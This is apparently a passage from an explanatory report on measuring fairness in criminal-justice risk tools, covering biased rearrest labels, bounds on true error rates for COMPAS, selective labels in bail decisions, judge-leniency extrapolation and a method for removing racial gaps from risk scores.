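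Title VII covers employment, so it would not help someone refused by a welfare office. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programmes that receive federal money, and agencies issued their own disparate-impact regulations under it. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations, so enforcement depends on the agencies. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the Education Department would now treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. Where an agency drops its rule, a gap in decision rates may have no federal legal consequence without evidence of intent.

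In the European Union, the equality directives still apply, but the AI Act's requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk will take effect later than planned. A draft of the Act that member states agreed in November 2022 would have required the data for these systems to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those for assessing benefit claims, examining asylum applications and helping judges apply the law. The later date applies to AI in regulated products. The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups, so even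 after those dates an agency will have to justify its choice of comparison under the equality directives and national law.

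## When a recorded event stands in for the true outcome

No dataset records everyone who reoffends, so researchers use rearrest as a proxy label. An offence enters the data only if someone notices it and the police identify and arrest a suspect. Some definitions also require a prosecutor to file a charge. Many offences are therefore never recorded, and innocent people are sometimes arrested. The record also mixes minor and serious offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, note that the manual for COMPAS defines recidivism as any new misdemeanor or felony within two years, so possessing drugs counts as much as robbery.

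*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that studies of risk tools often measure reoffending by rearrest or new conviction, and that field studies rarely discuss how data collection might distort their results. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that evaluators have called many such tools objective because any two people with the same age, gender and arrest record receive the same prediction. Matching predictions are weak evidence of fairness, because if police arrest one group more readily, two people with identical records may have behaved differently.

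### Random error and error that differs by group

Suppose a tool flags 50 people in each of two groups, and 30 of those flagged in group A and 40 in group B reoffend. The positive predictive values are 0.60 and 0.80, so a flag in group A is wrong twice as often. If the police catch every reoffender in group A but only three in four in group B, then 30 flagged people in each group are rearrested, and the tool appears to satisfy predictive parity.

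Random error does not hide this gap. If the police miss one reoffender in ten in both groups, whether or not the tool flagged them, the recorded predictive values are 0.54 and 0.72, each 10% below its true value but still clearly different. The true positive rate does not change, because the reoffenders the police catch are a random sample of all reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues prove both results.

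The false positive rate is an exception. Reoffenders whom the police miss are recorded as non-offenders, and a group with a higher base rate has more of them. Suppose that 10 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B reoffend, and that the tool flags 80 per cent of reoffenders in each group. It also wrongly flags 30 per cent of non-offenders in group A and 20 per cent in group B. If the police miss one reoffender in five in both groups, the recorded false positive rates are 31 and 30 per cent. Random error can therefore make unequal false positive rates look equal when base rates differ, but it cannot do the same for true positive rates or predictive values.

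Error can also depend on the characteristics the tool uses. If the police mostly patrol areas where high-scoring people live, they will catch a larger share of flagged reoffenders than of unflagged ones, and the recorded true positive rate will be too high.

The accuracy gap between groups can appear to shrink when measured against recorded labels, even as the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) demonstrates this by deliberately corrupting labels known to be correct in tests of software that outlines objects in pictures. On a set of celebrity photographs, raising the corruption from 50 to 75 per cent reduced the measured gap from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

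Biased labels can also harm a model during training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that flipping even a small proportion of one group's labels can worsen the gap in true positive rates. With fairly weak bias of this kind, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data may be better than including it.

### Bounds on the true error rates

Researchers usually do not know how many offences the police missed, so Fogliato and colleagues ask how large the error in rearrest data would have to be to change a conclusion about fairness. They assume the error is one-sided, meaning that everyone who was rearrested reoffended, but some people reoffended without being rearrested. They call these people hidden recidivists. The parameter α is the share of all defendants in the group who are hidden recidivists, not the share of reoffenders.

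Each defendant falls into one of four cells. Let p₁₁ be the share of the group who were rearrested and flagged, p₁₀ the share rearrested but not flagged, p₀₁ the share flagged but not rearrested, and p₀₀ the share with neither a rearrest nor a flag. Of the hidden reoffenders, a share α₁ of the group was flagged and a share α₀ was not, so α = α₀ + α₁. Moving them from the "did not reoffend" row to the "reoffended" row gives the true rates:

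FPR* = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

FNR* = (p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

PPV* = (p₁₁ + α₁) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

The data do not show how many of the hidden reoffenders the tool flagged. But for a given α, the extreme cases are that it flagged all of them or none of them, and these give the bounds:

(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR* ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ FNR* ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

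PPV ≤ PPV* ≤ (p₁₁ + α) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

These hold as long as α is no larger than either p₀₀ or p₀₁, since all the hidden reoffenders must be able to fit in either cell. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a more general version of the method, in which the analyst raises the assumed probability that the proxy differs from the true outcome until a fairness statistic is no longer informative.

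### Hidden reoffenders in the COMPAS data

Fogliato and colleagues treat Black defendants' records as accurate and set α at 0.12 for white defendants, as a hypothesis rather than an estimate. This value raises white defendants' reoffending rate from the recorded 39 per cent to 51 per cent, the rate recorded for Black defendants. It implies that nearly one in four white reoffenders escaped arrest.

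For every 1,000 white defendants, the recorded rates imply that 390 were rearrested, of whom the tool flagged 203 and missed 187. Of the other 610, it flagged 140. If 120 of those 610 had in fact reoffended, the group would contain 510 reoffenders and 490 non-offenders. If the tool had flagged all 120, only 20 of its flags would be wrong, and the false positive rate would be 20/490. If it had flagged none of them, it would have missed 307 reoffenders, and the false negative rate would be 307/510.

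| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| White defendants, if the tool flagged all hidden reoffenders | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| White defendants, if it flagged them at the same rate as known reoffenders | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| White defendants, if it flagged none of them | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
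| Black defendants, as recorded | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

However many of the 120 hidden reoffenders the tool flagged, white defendants have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants, so both gaps that ProPublica reported remain. The near-equality of predictive values, which Northpointe relied on to defend the tool, is much less robust. If the tool flagged more than about 13 of the 120, its flags were right more often for white defendants than for Black defendants.

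At least one of the two error gaps would also be larger than recorded. The false positive gap shrinks only if the tool flagged fewer than 23 per cent of the hidden reoffenders, and the false negative gap shrinks only if it flagged more than 52 per cent. Between those figures, both gaps grow. Fogliato and colleagues think it unlikely that the tool flagged a larger share of hidden reoffenders than of known ones. If they are right, the false negative gap is at least as large as recorded.

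This answers a common interpretation of the COMPAS dispute, that the unequal error rates are just a by-product of unequal reoffending rates. Equal base rates make it possible for a tool to satisfy all the criteria at once, but they do not make it happen. A group's flag rate is an average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by its base rate:

P(Ŷ=1) = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If two groups had the same reoffending rate (p), TPR and FPR, the tool would flag them equally often. COMPAS flagged about a third of white defendants and 59 per cent of Black defendants. Even if discovering more white reoffenders made p equal for both groups, the flags would not change, so at least one error rate would still differ.

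Calibration is even more sensitive to hidden offending. The COMPAS scores passed a statistical test of calibration by race, but 20 hidden reoffenders among the 2,454 white defendants could reverse the result if all of them had a score of 8. When Fogliato and colleagues required the hidden reoffenders to be more spread out, 30 were enough.

The same kind of error can make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If about 7 per cent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, that could explain the whole discrepancy. An agency that responded by lowering the score for white offenders might then introduce a bias.

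These bounds can be very wide. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. For white defendants it is about 0.69 on the recorded data, but with α at 0.12 it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84, where chance would give 0.5. Hidden reoffenders are probably scattered across the scores, so the extremes are unlikely, but they cannot be ruled out from the arrest data alone.

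### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers try to avoid the problem by counting only arrests for violent crime. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a violent crime than for possessing drugs, and the racial mix of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the mix in arrest records. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines this approach using police records from 16 US states for 2007 to 2016. It selects incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white, and calculates how often an incident led to an arrest.

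| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, the opposite of what critics of arrest data usually expect. Most of this gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the figures were 54 and 57 per cent. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

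The study covers only crimes that the police knew about and cannot identify wrongful arrests, but it is good evidence that arrests for violent crime are not a neutral measure of violent offending. Arrest rates also differ between offences. Only about a quarter of the reported rapes led to an arrest, so a tool trained on arrests will greatly underestimate the risk that sex offenders pose.

For drug crime, the bias seems to be in the opposite direction. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. The direction of the error in a general rearrest measure, such as the one for COMPAS, therefore depends on the mix of crimes and where they happen.

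Suppose instead that 100 in every 1,000 Black defendants reoffended without an arrest, and that the white defendants' records are accurate. The false positive rate for Black defendants is then between 0.31 and 0.57, compared with 0.23 for white defendants, and their false negative rate is between 0.23 and 0.40, compared with 0.48. Both gaps keep their direction, but the predictive value for Black defendants could be as high as 0.79, so predictive parity is again in doubt. If 120 per 1,000 white defendants and 100 per 1,000 Black defendants reoffended without an arrest, the ranges of possible false negative rates would overlap between 0.37 and 0.40, so that gap could disappear.

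### Neighbourhood data

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) demonstrates that giving a model more information can worsen its predictions of the true outcome, even though it usually improves predictions of the recorded outcome. Developers often assume that more information can only improve a model's predictions.

If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But any offence they do commit is still more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained to predict arrests therefore assigns a higher risk to people in the heavily policed neighbourhood than to others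 with the same arrest record, when it should assign them a lower risk of offending.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general condition. For models in which the extra feature has a linear effect, developers should leave it out if, among people who are alike on the other features, it correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, the usual advice that more information helps still holds.

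They illustrated the condition with 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. A simple model used age and past arrests, and a second model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knew who had truly reoffended, the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simple model predicted better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere. The second model predicted better when those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The study shows that neighbourhood data can make predictions of crime worse, but not that it does so in this county.

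Some health care datasets allow a more direct test because they record both a proxy and something closer to the true outcome. American health systems have used predicted medical spending to choose patients for extra care, although the aim is to find those with the greatest need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending, using a synthetic version of real patient records. Whatever the size of the programme, the model that left out past spending and demographic details selected more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

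### Whether fairness reduces accuracy

Critics argue that fairness constraints make predictions less accurate, which in criminal justice would mean that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains that, in theory, if the most accurate model makes more errors for one group and no one can improve it for that group, the only way to equalize the errors is to make the model worse for everyone else. It also cites work in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had.

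In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) objects that "accuracy" in the claimed tradeoff between fairness and accuracy means accuracy at predicting whatever outcome the developers chose. A fairness constraint may reduce a model's ability to predict rearrest without reducing its ability to predict crime.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply this argument to COMPAS by training a series of models on its data and adjusting them towards demographic parity. In the model closest to parity, measured accuracy fell by 31 per cent for Black defendants and by 4.5 per cent for everyone else. The article is inconsistent about which error it calls a false positive, but its explanation implies that the number of Black defendants rated low-risk who were later rearrested rose from 107 to 250, while the number rated high-risk who were not rearrested fell from 63 to 2.

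Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute that this loss is real. They argue that courts are concerned with violent crime, while the data record arrests of all kinds, and they cite figures showing that Black people make up 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users but 29 per cent of drug arrests. They reason that if the original model was a biased measure of reoffending, a fairness constraint should correct the bias without reducing accuracy on the outcome that matters.

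When arrests stand in for reoffending, enforcing demographic parity can raise or lower a model's true accuracy. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in each group reoffend. Police arrest all 50 reoffenders in group A but only 30 in group B. A model that predicts arrest perfectly flags 50 people in group A and 30 in group B, and it is right about reoffending for 180 of the 200 people, or 90 per cent. To reach demographic parity, the developers make it flag 20 more people in group B. Measured against arrests, its accuracy falls from 100 to 90 per cent. Measured against reoffending, its accuracy rises to 100 per cent if those 20 people are the reoffenders who were not arrested, but falls to about 86 per cent if the model picks them at random from everyone in group B who was not arrested. If the developers instead reach parity by removing 20 flags from group A, true accuracy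 falls to 80 per cent.

The best reply to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai is therefore that a biased proxy does not make every fairness constraint an improvement. Demographic parity changes how many people in each group are flagged, but it does not help the model identify the right people. It also assumes that the records err in a particular direction. For robbery and assault, Fogliato and colleagues' arrest rates suggest that the records miss more Black offenders than white ones, so a constraint that lowers Black defendants' risk ratings could make predictions of violent crime worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have no data on actual offending, so they cannot show that their adjusted model predicts it better. Their argument does show that predicting rearrest less accurately is not enough to establish that the public is less safe.

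Better records would not always remove the conflict between accuracy and fairness. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) reports that accuracy and fairness rose together when the researchers tested their models on simulated fair labels, but this result depends on the simulation's assumptions about what is fair. If true reoffending rates differ between groups, even a perfect tool violates demographic parity, so enforcing parity would still reduce accuracy.

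If the drug arrests are the problem, a more direct remedy is to predict violent arrests instead, although these are rarer and have biases of their own. Another is to model the recording error. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) treats offending as an unobserved quantity that produces arrests at a rate that depends on policing. In a simulation based on the neighbourhood example, this model predicted offending better than one that left the neighbourhood out. But arrest data cannot determine every part of such a model, so researchers have to supply some of the numbers, such as how strongly offending affects arrests. For a similar model of undiagnosed diabetes, Mikhaeil and colleagues could draw on public health research into how common the disease is. For crime, the nearest equivalents are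 surveys of victims and of offenders, which depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

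## When outcomes are seen only for some people

Arrest records are an imperfect guide to what released defendants did, but no record exists of what detained defendants would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem. Detained defendants do appear in court, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that they appear because they are detained, so their appearance does not show whether they would have come if released.

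Outcomes can be missing even when a judge grants bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that defendants who cannot pay may stay in jail until trial. The people with missing outcomes therefore include some who were jailed only because they were poor, as well as those the judge thought dangerous.

### Bounds on the base rate

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases from each of two groups. The judge releases 700 people in group A, of whom 140 offend, and 500 people in group B, of whom 100 offend.

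| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 140 | 100 |
| Released and did not offend | 560 | 400 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 300 | 500 |
| Offence rate among the released | 140/700 = 20% | 100/500 = 20% |
| Base rate if no detained person would have offended | 140/1,000 = 14% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Base rate if every detained person would have offended | 440/1,000 = 44% | 600/1,000 = 60% |

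The offence rate among released defendants is the same in both groups, but the base rate could be anywhere from 14 to 44 per cent in group A and from 10 to 60 per cent in group B. If π is the share of a group that the judge releases and m is the offence rate among those released, the bounds on the base rate p are

πm ≤ p ≤ πm + (1 − π)

The bounds differ by 1 − π, the share of the group in detention, so collecting more cases of the same kind does not narrow them. An analyst who treats detained defendants' lack of new arrests as good behaviour will get the lower bound and may mistake it for the base rate.

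The error rates of the judge's decisions are just as uncertain. If 60 per cent of the detained people in group A would have offended, compared with 20 per cent in group B, then the judge detained 120 of group A's 680 non-offenders (18 per cent) and 400 of group B's 800 (50 per cent). If the percentages were reversed, the judge would have detained 30 per cent of the non-offenders in group A and 33 per cent in group B. Both possibilities are consistent with the table.

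Calculating the metric only among released defendants does not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap calculated this way is always zero. Equal opportunity here compares groups by the share of non-offenders (defendants who would not offend if released) whom the judge released. Among released defendants, that share is 100 per cent in every group, however many non-offenders are in jail.

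Bounds from real courts are also wide. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 cases that New York City judges heard between November 2008 and November 2013. They counted a missed court date or a new arrest before the end of the case as misconduct. Judges released about 77 per cent of white defendants and 70 per cent of Black defendants. Because it is unknown what the others would have done, the share who would have committed misconduct if released could be anywhere from 20.4 to 43.7 per cent for white defendants and from 23.1 to 53.6 per cent for Black defendants.

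### Reweighting by recorded facts

An analyst can replace the bounds with a single estimate by assuming that the judge's choices depended only on facts in the file. Suppose the only relevant fact is whether a defendant has a previous conviction. The analyst can then use released people with convictions to represent detained people with convictions, and released people without convictions to represent detained people without convictions. Each released person gets a weight equal to the number of people in their category divided by the number in that category whom the judge released.

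| Group B | All | Released | Offended | Weight | Weighted offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No previous conviction | 600 | 400 | 60 | 1.5 | 90 |
| Previous conviction | 400 | 100 | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | | 250 |

The estimated base rate is 25 per cent. The unweighted figure of 20 per cent is too low because people with convictions make up 40 per cent of the group but only 20 per cent of those released.

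This method requires that, within each category, detained people would have offended at the same rate as released people. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that this may not hold when officials use unrecorded "soft information", such as impressions from an interview. Bail judges see defendants in person or by video, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that their decisions probably depend on information that is not in the data. If judges use that information well, detained people are riskier than their files suggest. Suppose that 25 per cent of the detained people without convictions and 60 per cent of those with convictions would have offended. The true base rate would then be 33 per cent, 8 points higher than the reweighted estimate.

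A compromise is to limit how much the unrecorded information can matter. If detained people would offend at least as often as released people in the same category, but no more than twice as often, group B's base rate must be between 25 and 40 per cent, a much narrower range than the original 10 to 60 per cent. But the analyst has to justify the factor of two from outside the data, and the assumption might be wrong if judges often detain people who are safer than average for their category.

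Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that people in every category have some chance of release. If the judge had detained everyone with a conviction, no released person could represent them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is common, since the law may make some defendants ineligible for bail. It proposes inferring the missing outcomes from agreement among experts. If judges consistently detain a certain kind of defendant, the analyst records those defendants as people who would have offended. This is reasonable when the judges agree for good reasons. But if they all overestimate the danger from the same people, the recorded outcomes will be wrong in the same way, and a fairness metric will count those detentions as correct.

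### Judges with different release rates

Courts often assign cases by rota, so which judge defendants face depends on when and where they were arrested. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment because it works much like a lottery, although it wasn't designed as one. Some judges release many more people than others, which lets researchers observe outcomes for defendants whom stricter judges would have detained.

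Suppose four judges each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases from group A. One of them, the judge from the first example, releases 70 per cent.

| Release rate | Released | Offended | Offence rate among the released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 108 | 18% |
| 70% | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| 80% | 800 | 176 | 22% |
| 90% | 900 | 216 | 24% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |

Random assignment means that the four judges' defendants have about the same base rate. The offence rate among released defendants rises with the release rate because the more lenient judges also release riskier people. It rises by 2 points for every 10-point increase in releases, so a judge who released everybody would see a rate of 26 per cent. Such a judge would have no missing outcomes, so 26 per cent is the estimated base rate for the whole group.

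The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- Assignment must really be close to random, at least among cases in the same court at the same time.
- Judges must affect offending only through their release decisions. If strict judges also frightened released defendants into behaving better, the comparison would mix the two effects.
- The trend must continue beyond the most lenient judge.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. The straight line implies that 44 of the final 100 defendants would offend, but even the most lenient judge detained them, so their outcomes are unknown. An analyst who rejects the assumption can apply the earlier bounds to the judge who releases 90 per cent. This puts the base rate between 21.6 and 31.6 per cent, which is still a much narrower range than 14 to 44 per cent.

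Extrapolation is riskier when judges detain a group more often. Suppose the same four judges release 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of group B, and the offence rates among those released are 18, 20, 22 and 24 per cent. The straight line gives a base rate of 30 per cent, but it extends 30 points beyond the most lenient judge's release rate, and the bounds on the base rate from that judge's cases are 16.8 and 46.8 per cent.

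We can fill in the rest of the first judge's confusion matrix using the estimated base rates of 26 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B. The judge released 560 of 740 non-offenders in group A, or 76 per cent, and 400 of 700 in group B, or 57 per cent. Among offenders, the judge released 54 per cent in group A and 33 per cent in group B. Group B did worse on both comparisons, which the equal offence rates among released defendants did not show.

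Researchers can answer some questions about algorithms without extrapolating. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier research that compared algorithms with bail judges using a method called contraction. The researcher starts with the 900 people whom the most lenient judge released and has the algorithm choose 100 of them to detain. The outcomes of the other 800 are all on record. If 150 of them offended, the algorithm did better than the judge who released 80 per cent and saw 176 offences. The earlier studies found that algorithms could outperform some judges on this test. However, the test covers only people whom the lenient judge released, so it can't show how the algorithm treats the rest.

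### Racial disparities in New York bail decisions

Arnold and colleagues applied the extrapolation method to 268 New York judges. Supervising judges in each county courthouse assign bail judges to shifts by rota, and most defendants appear shortly after arrest, so it is hard for police or lawyers to choose the judge. The study defines discrimination as a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning whether they would commit misconduct if released. It calculates the gap separately for people who would and would not commit misconduct, then averages the two gaps, weighted by each type's share of all defendants. In the example above, the gap is 20.5 points for those who would commit misconduct and 18.5 for those who would not. Those who would commit misconduct are 28 per cent of all defendants, so the weighted average is 19 points.

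New York judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, after adjustment for court and time. Arnold and colleagues used three kinds of extrapolation to estimate how much of that gap remained between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

| Extrapolation | Base rate, white defendants | Base rate, Black defendants | Release gap at equal misconduct potential |
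|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local line, fitted mainly to the most lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

Differences in misconduct risk therefore explain between a fifth and two-fifths of the gap, and the rest meets the study's definition of discrimination. The size of the estimate depends on the curve, but its direction is more certain. If the white base rate is 34.6 per cent, the Black base rate would have to be 51.6 per cent for the estimated discrimination to be zero, which is close to the highest value the data allow. Bounds based on a release rate of 90 per cent, which need no extrapolation to 100 per cent, put the discrimination between 4 and 7 points.

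Arnold and colleagues also tested the method on the misconduct rate that a statistical model predicted from recorded characteristics, which they could calculate for everyone. The local line's estimates came close to the known averages, although the average for white defendants fell just outside the margin of error. This result is encouraging, but it cannot show that the method works equally well for risks that only the judge could see.

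Controlling for criminal history and type of charge reduced the estimated discrimination from 4.2 to 3.5 points, but the smaller figure is not necessarily more accurate. If earlier policing gave Black defendants longer records than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, a judge who relies on those records will disadvantage Black defendants, and an analyst who controls for the records will miss part of that effect.

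An algorithm can produce a similar gap without using race. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) examined a model that predicted misconduct from charges and criminal history. When set to release the same share of people as the judges did, the model would recommend release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. Estimating the gap from released defendants alone made it 1.2 points smaller, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Missing outcomes therefore caused little distortion in New York, where judges released almost three-quarters of defendants, but the distortion could be larger in a court that detained most people.

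### Removing the gap from a risk score

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use the variation between judges to correct a risk score. Their sample has 567,687 New York cases and 265 judges from the same period. They start with a conventional model that predicts misconduct from 12 facts, including age, sex, current charge and previous convictions. The model leaves out race and is trained only on released defendants.

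They define algorithmic discrimination as the difference in average scores between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. In symbols, it is the coefficient Δ in the regression

Ŷ = α + ΔG + φY* + ε

where Ŷ is the score, G is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants, Y* is misconduct potential, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the gap is also a sum:

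Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γ₁₂β₁₂

Here β is the weight the model gives to an input, and Γ is the racial difference in that input among people with the same misconduct potential. Suppose that, among defendants with the same potential, 30 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants have a previous felony conviction, so Γ is 0.10. If a conviction adds 10 points to the risk score, β is 10 and this input adds 0.10 × 10 = 1 point to the gap.

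In the conventional model, nearly all inputs raised Black defendants' scores relative to white defendants with the same potential. Together they made the average score 2.5 percentage points, or 8 per cent, higher for Black defendants. A small difference in scores can affect many people near the cutoff. At New York's average detention rate, the model would recommend release about 5 per cent less often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential.

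Arnold and colleagues correct the inputs by subtracting Γ from each one for Black defendants, which they call purging. In the example, the conviction input changes from 1 to 0.9 for a Black defendant with a conviction and from 0 to −0.1 for one without. The adjusted inputs no longer differ by race on average among people with the same misconduct potential, so no weighted sum of them can produce a gap. The researchers then calculate new weights that predict misconduct from the adjusted inputs.

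Both steps need information about detained defendants. The calculation requires only some averages for the whole population, such as the misconduct rate and how strongly misconduct is associated with race and with each input, rather than each person's misconduct potential. Arnold and colleagues calculated each of these averages among the people each judge released, then extrapolated to a release rate of 100 per cent.

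The corrected model has a gap of zero by construction. It is also more accurate, with a mean squared error 12.1 per cent lower than the conventional model's. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of misconduct and the outcome, coded as 1 for misconduct and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0.3 has a squared error of 0.49 if the defendant commits misconduct and 0.09 if not.

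The combined gains in fairness and accuracy, which Arnold and colleagues call a rare "free lunch", come from different steps. Correcting for the missing outcomes alone reduced the error by about 12.5 per cent and left the racial gap almost unchanged. Purging the inputs then removed the gap but lost a little of the accuracy gained. An agency that had already corrected its model for missing outcomes would therefore lose a little accuracy by purging the inputs.

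The accuracy figure also depends on the extrapolation. Nobody observed what detained defendants would have done, so the researchers calculated the error from the same extrapolated averages they used to choose the model's weights. A model that minimises an estimated error is bound to do well on that estimate. The fairness result depends less on the extrapolation. The conventional model's gap stayed between 2.4 and 2.7 points under the other extrapolations, and a version of the purge that used only released defendants left a gap of 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

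Misconduct in this study includes rearrest, which is an imperfect proxy for offending. The study can use differences between judges to infer what misconduct would have been recorded if detained people had been released, but not which offences the police would have missed. If the police are more likely to arrest Black defendants for the same behaviour, the method will understate discrimination. It could overstate discrimination for robbery and assault, where Fogliato and colleagues found higher arrest rates for white offenders.

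Using missed court dates as the outcome avoids most of this problem and fits the law better. New York told its judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear (Arnold et al., 2022). When Arnold and colleagues trained the conventional model on missed court dates alone, the gap was 1.1 points, compared with 2.4 for rearrest alone. Much of the headline gap of 2.5 points therefore comes from rearrest, which New York judges were not supposed to consider.

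Δ can also be zero when racial disparities exist, because it averages the differences among people who would and would not commit misconduct. A disadvantage for Black non-offenders could cancel out an advantage for Black offenders. Because the estimated base rates differ by race, a model with a gap of zero will also generally fail other criteria, such as calibration.

The corrected model also uses race explicitly, so two defendants with identical files receive different scores if one is Black and the other is white. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as disparate treatment under American law, while the conventional model could be open to a disparate-impact claim. They describe the legal position as unclear, and a court that adopted the corrected model would be taking a real legal risk.

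### Testing for a better algorithm

A plaintiff in a disparate-impact case may have to show that a less discriminatory algorithm would work as well as the one in use. This is difficult when many outcomes are missing, because the alternative may be accurate for the people whose outcomes are recorded but less accurate for everyone else. Liu and colleagues show that it is sometimes possible to prove that an alternative is better without assuming anything about how officials selected the people whose outcomes are recorded.

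They compare algorithms on three quantities: the error rate in each of two groups and the difference between the groups' decision rates, called the demographic parity gap. An alternative is better if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The demographic parity gap does not depend on outcomes, so only the error rates are uncertain.

The method fills in each missing outcome by assuming that the existing algorithm's decision was correct. If the algorithm would detain a person, the analyst assumes that the person would have offended, and if it would release them, that they would not have. This is the most favourable assumption for the existing algorithm, so an alternative that still has lower error rates must have lower error rates whatever the missing outcomes are.

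Suppose an alternative changes the decision for 100 people in a group, and 80 of them have recorded outcomes. The alternative is right about 60 of the 80 and wrong about 20, so it makes 40 fewer errors among them. Even if it is wrong about all 20 people with missing outcomes, it makes 20 fewer errors overall. If only 50 of the 100 people had recorded outcomes and the alternative was right about 40 of them, it would make 30 fewer errors among those 50 but could make 50 more among the rest, so the comparison would not show whether it makes fewer errors overall.

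Liu and colleagues prove that when the existing algorithm fails this test, a single alternative reduces the error rate in both groups without widening the parity gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. They give a formula for this alternative, which does not require knowing which group a person belongs to. When the existing algorithm passes, a better one may exist, but the data are also consistent with there being none.

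The result holds only if the outcome is yes-or-no and every combination of recorded characteristics includes some people with each outcome on record. It therefore does not apply to types of defendants whom judges never release. It also covers only error rates and demographic parity. Comparing false positive rates would be harder, because the missing outcomes would affect the fairness measure as well as the accuracy measure.

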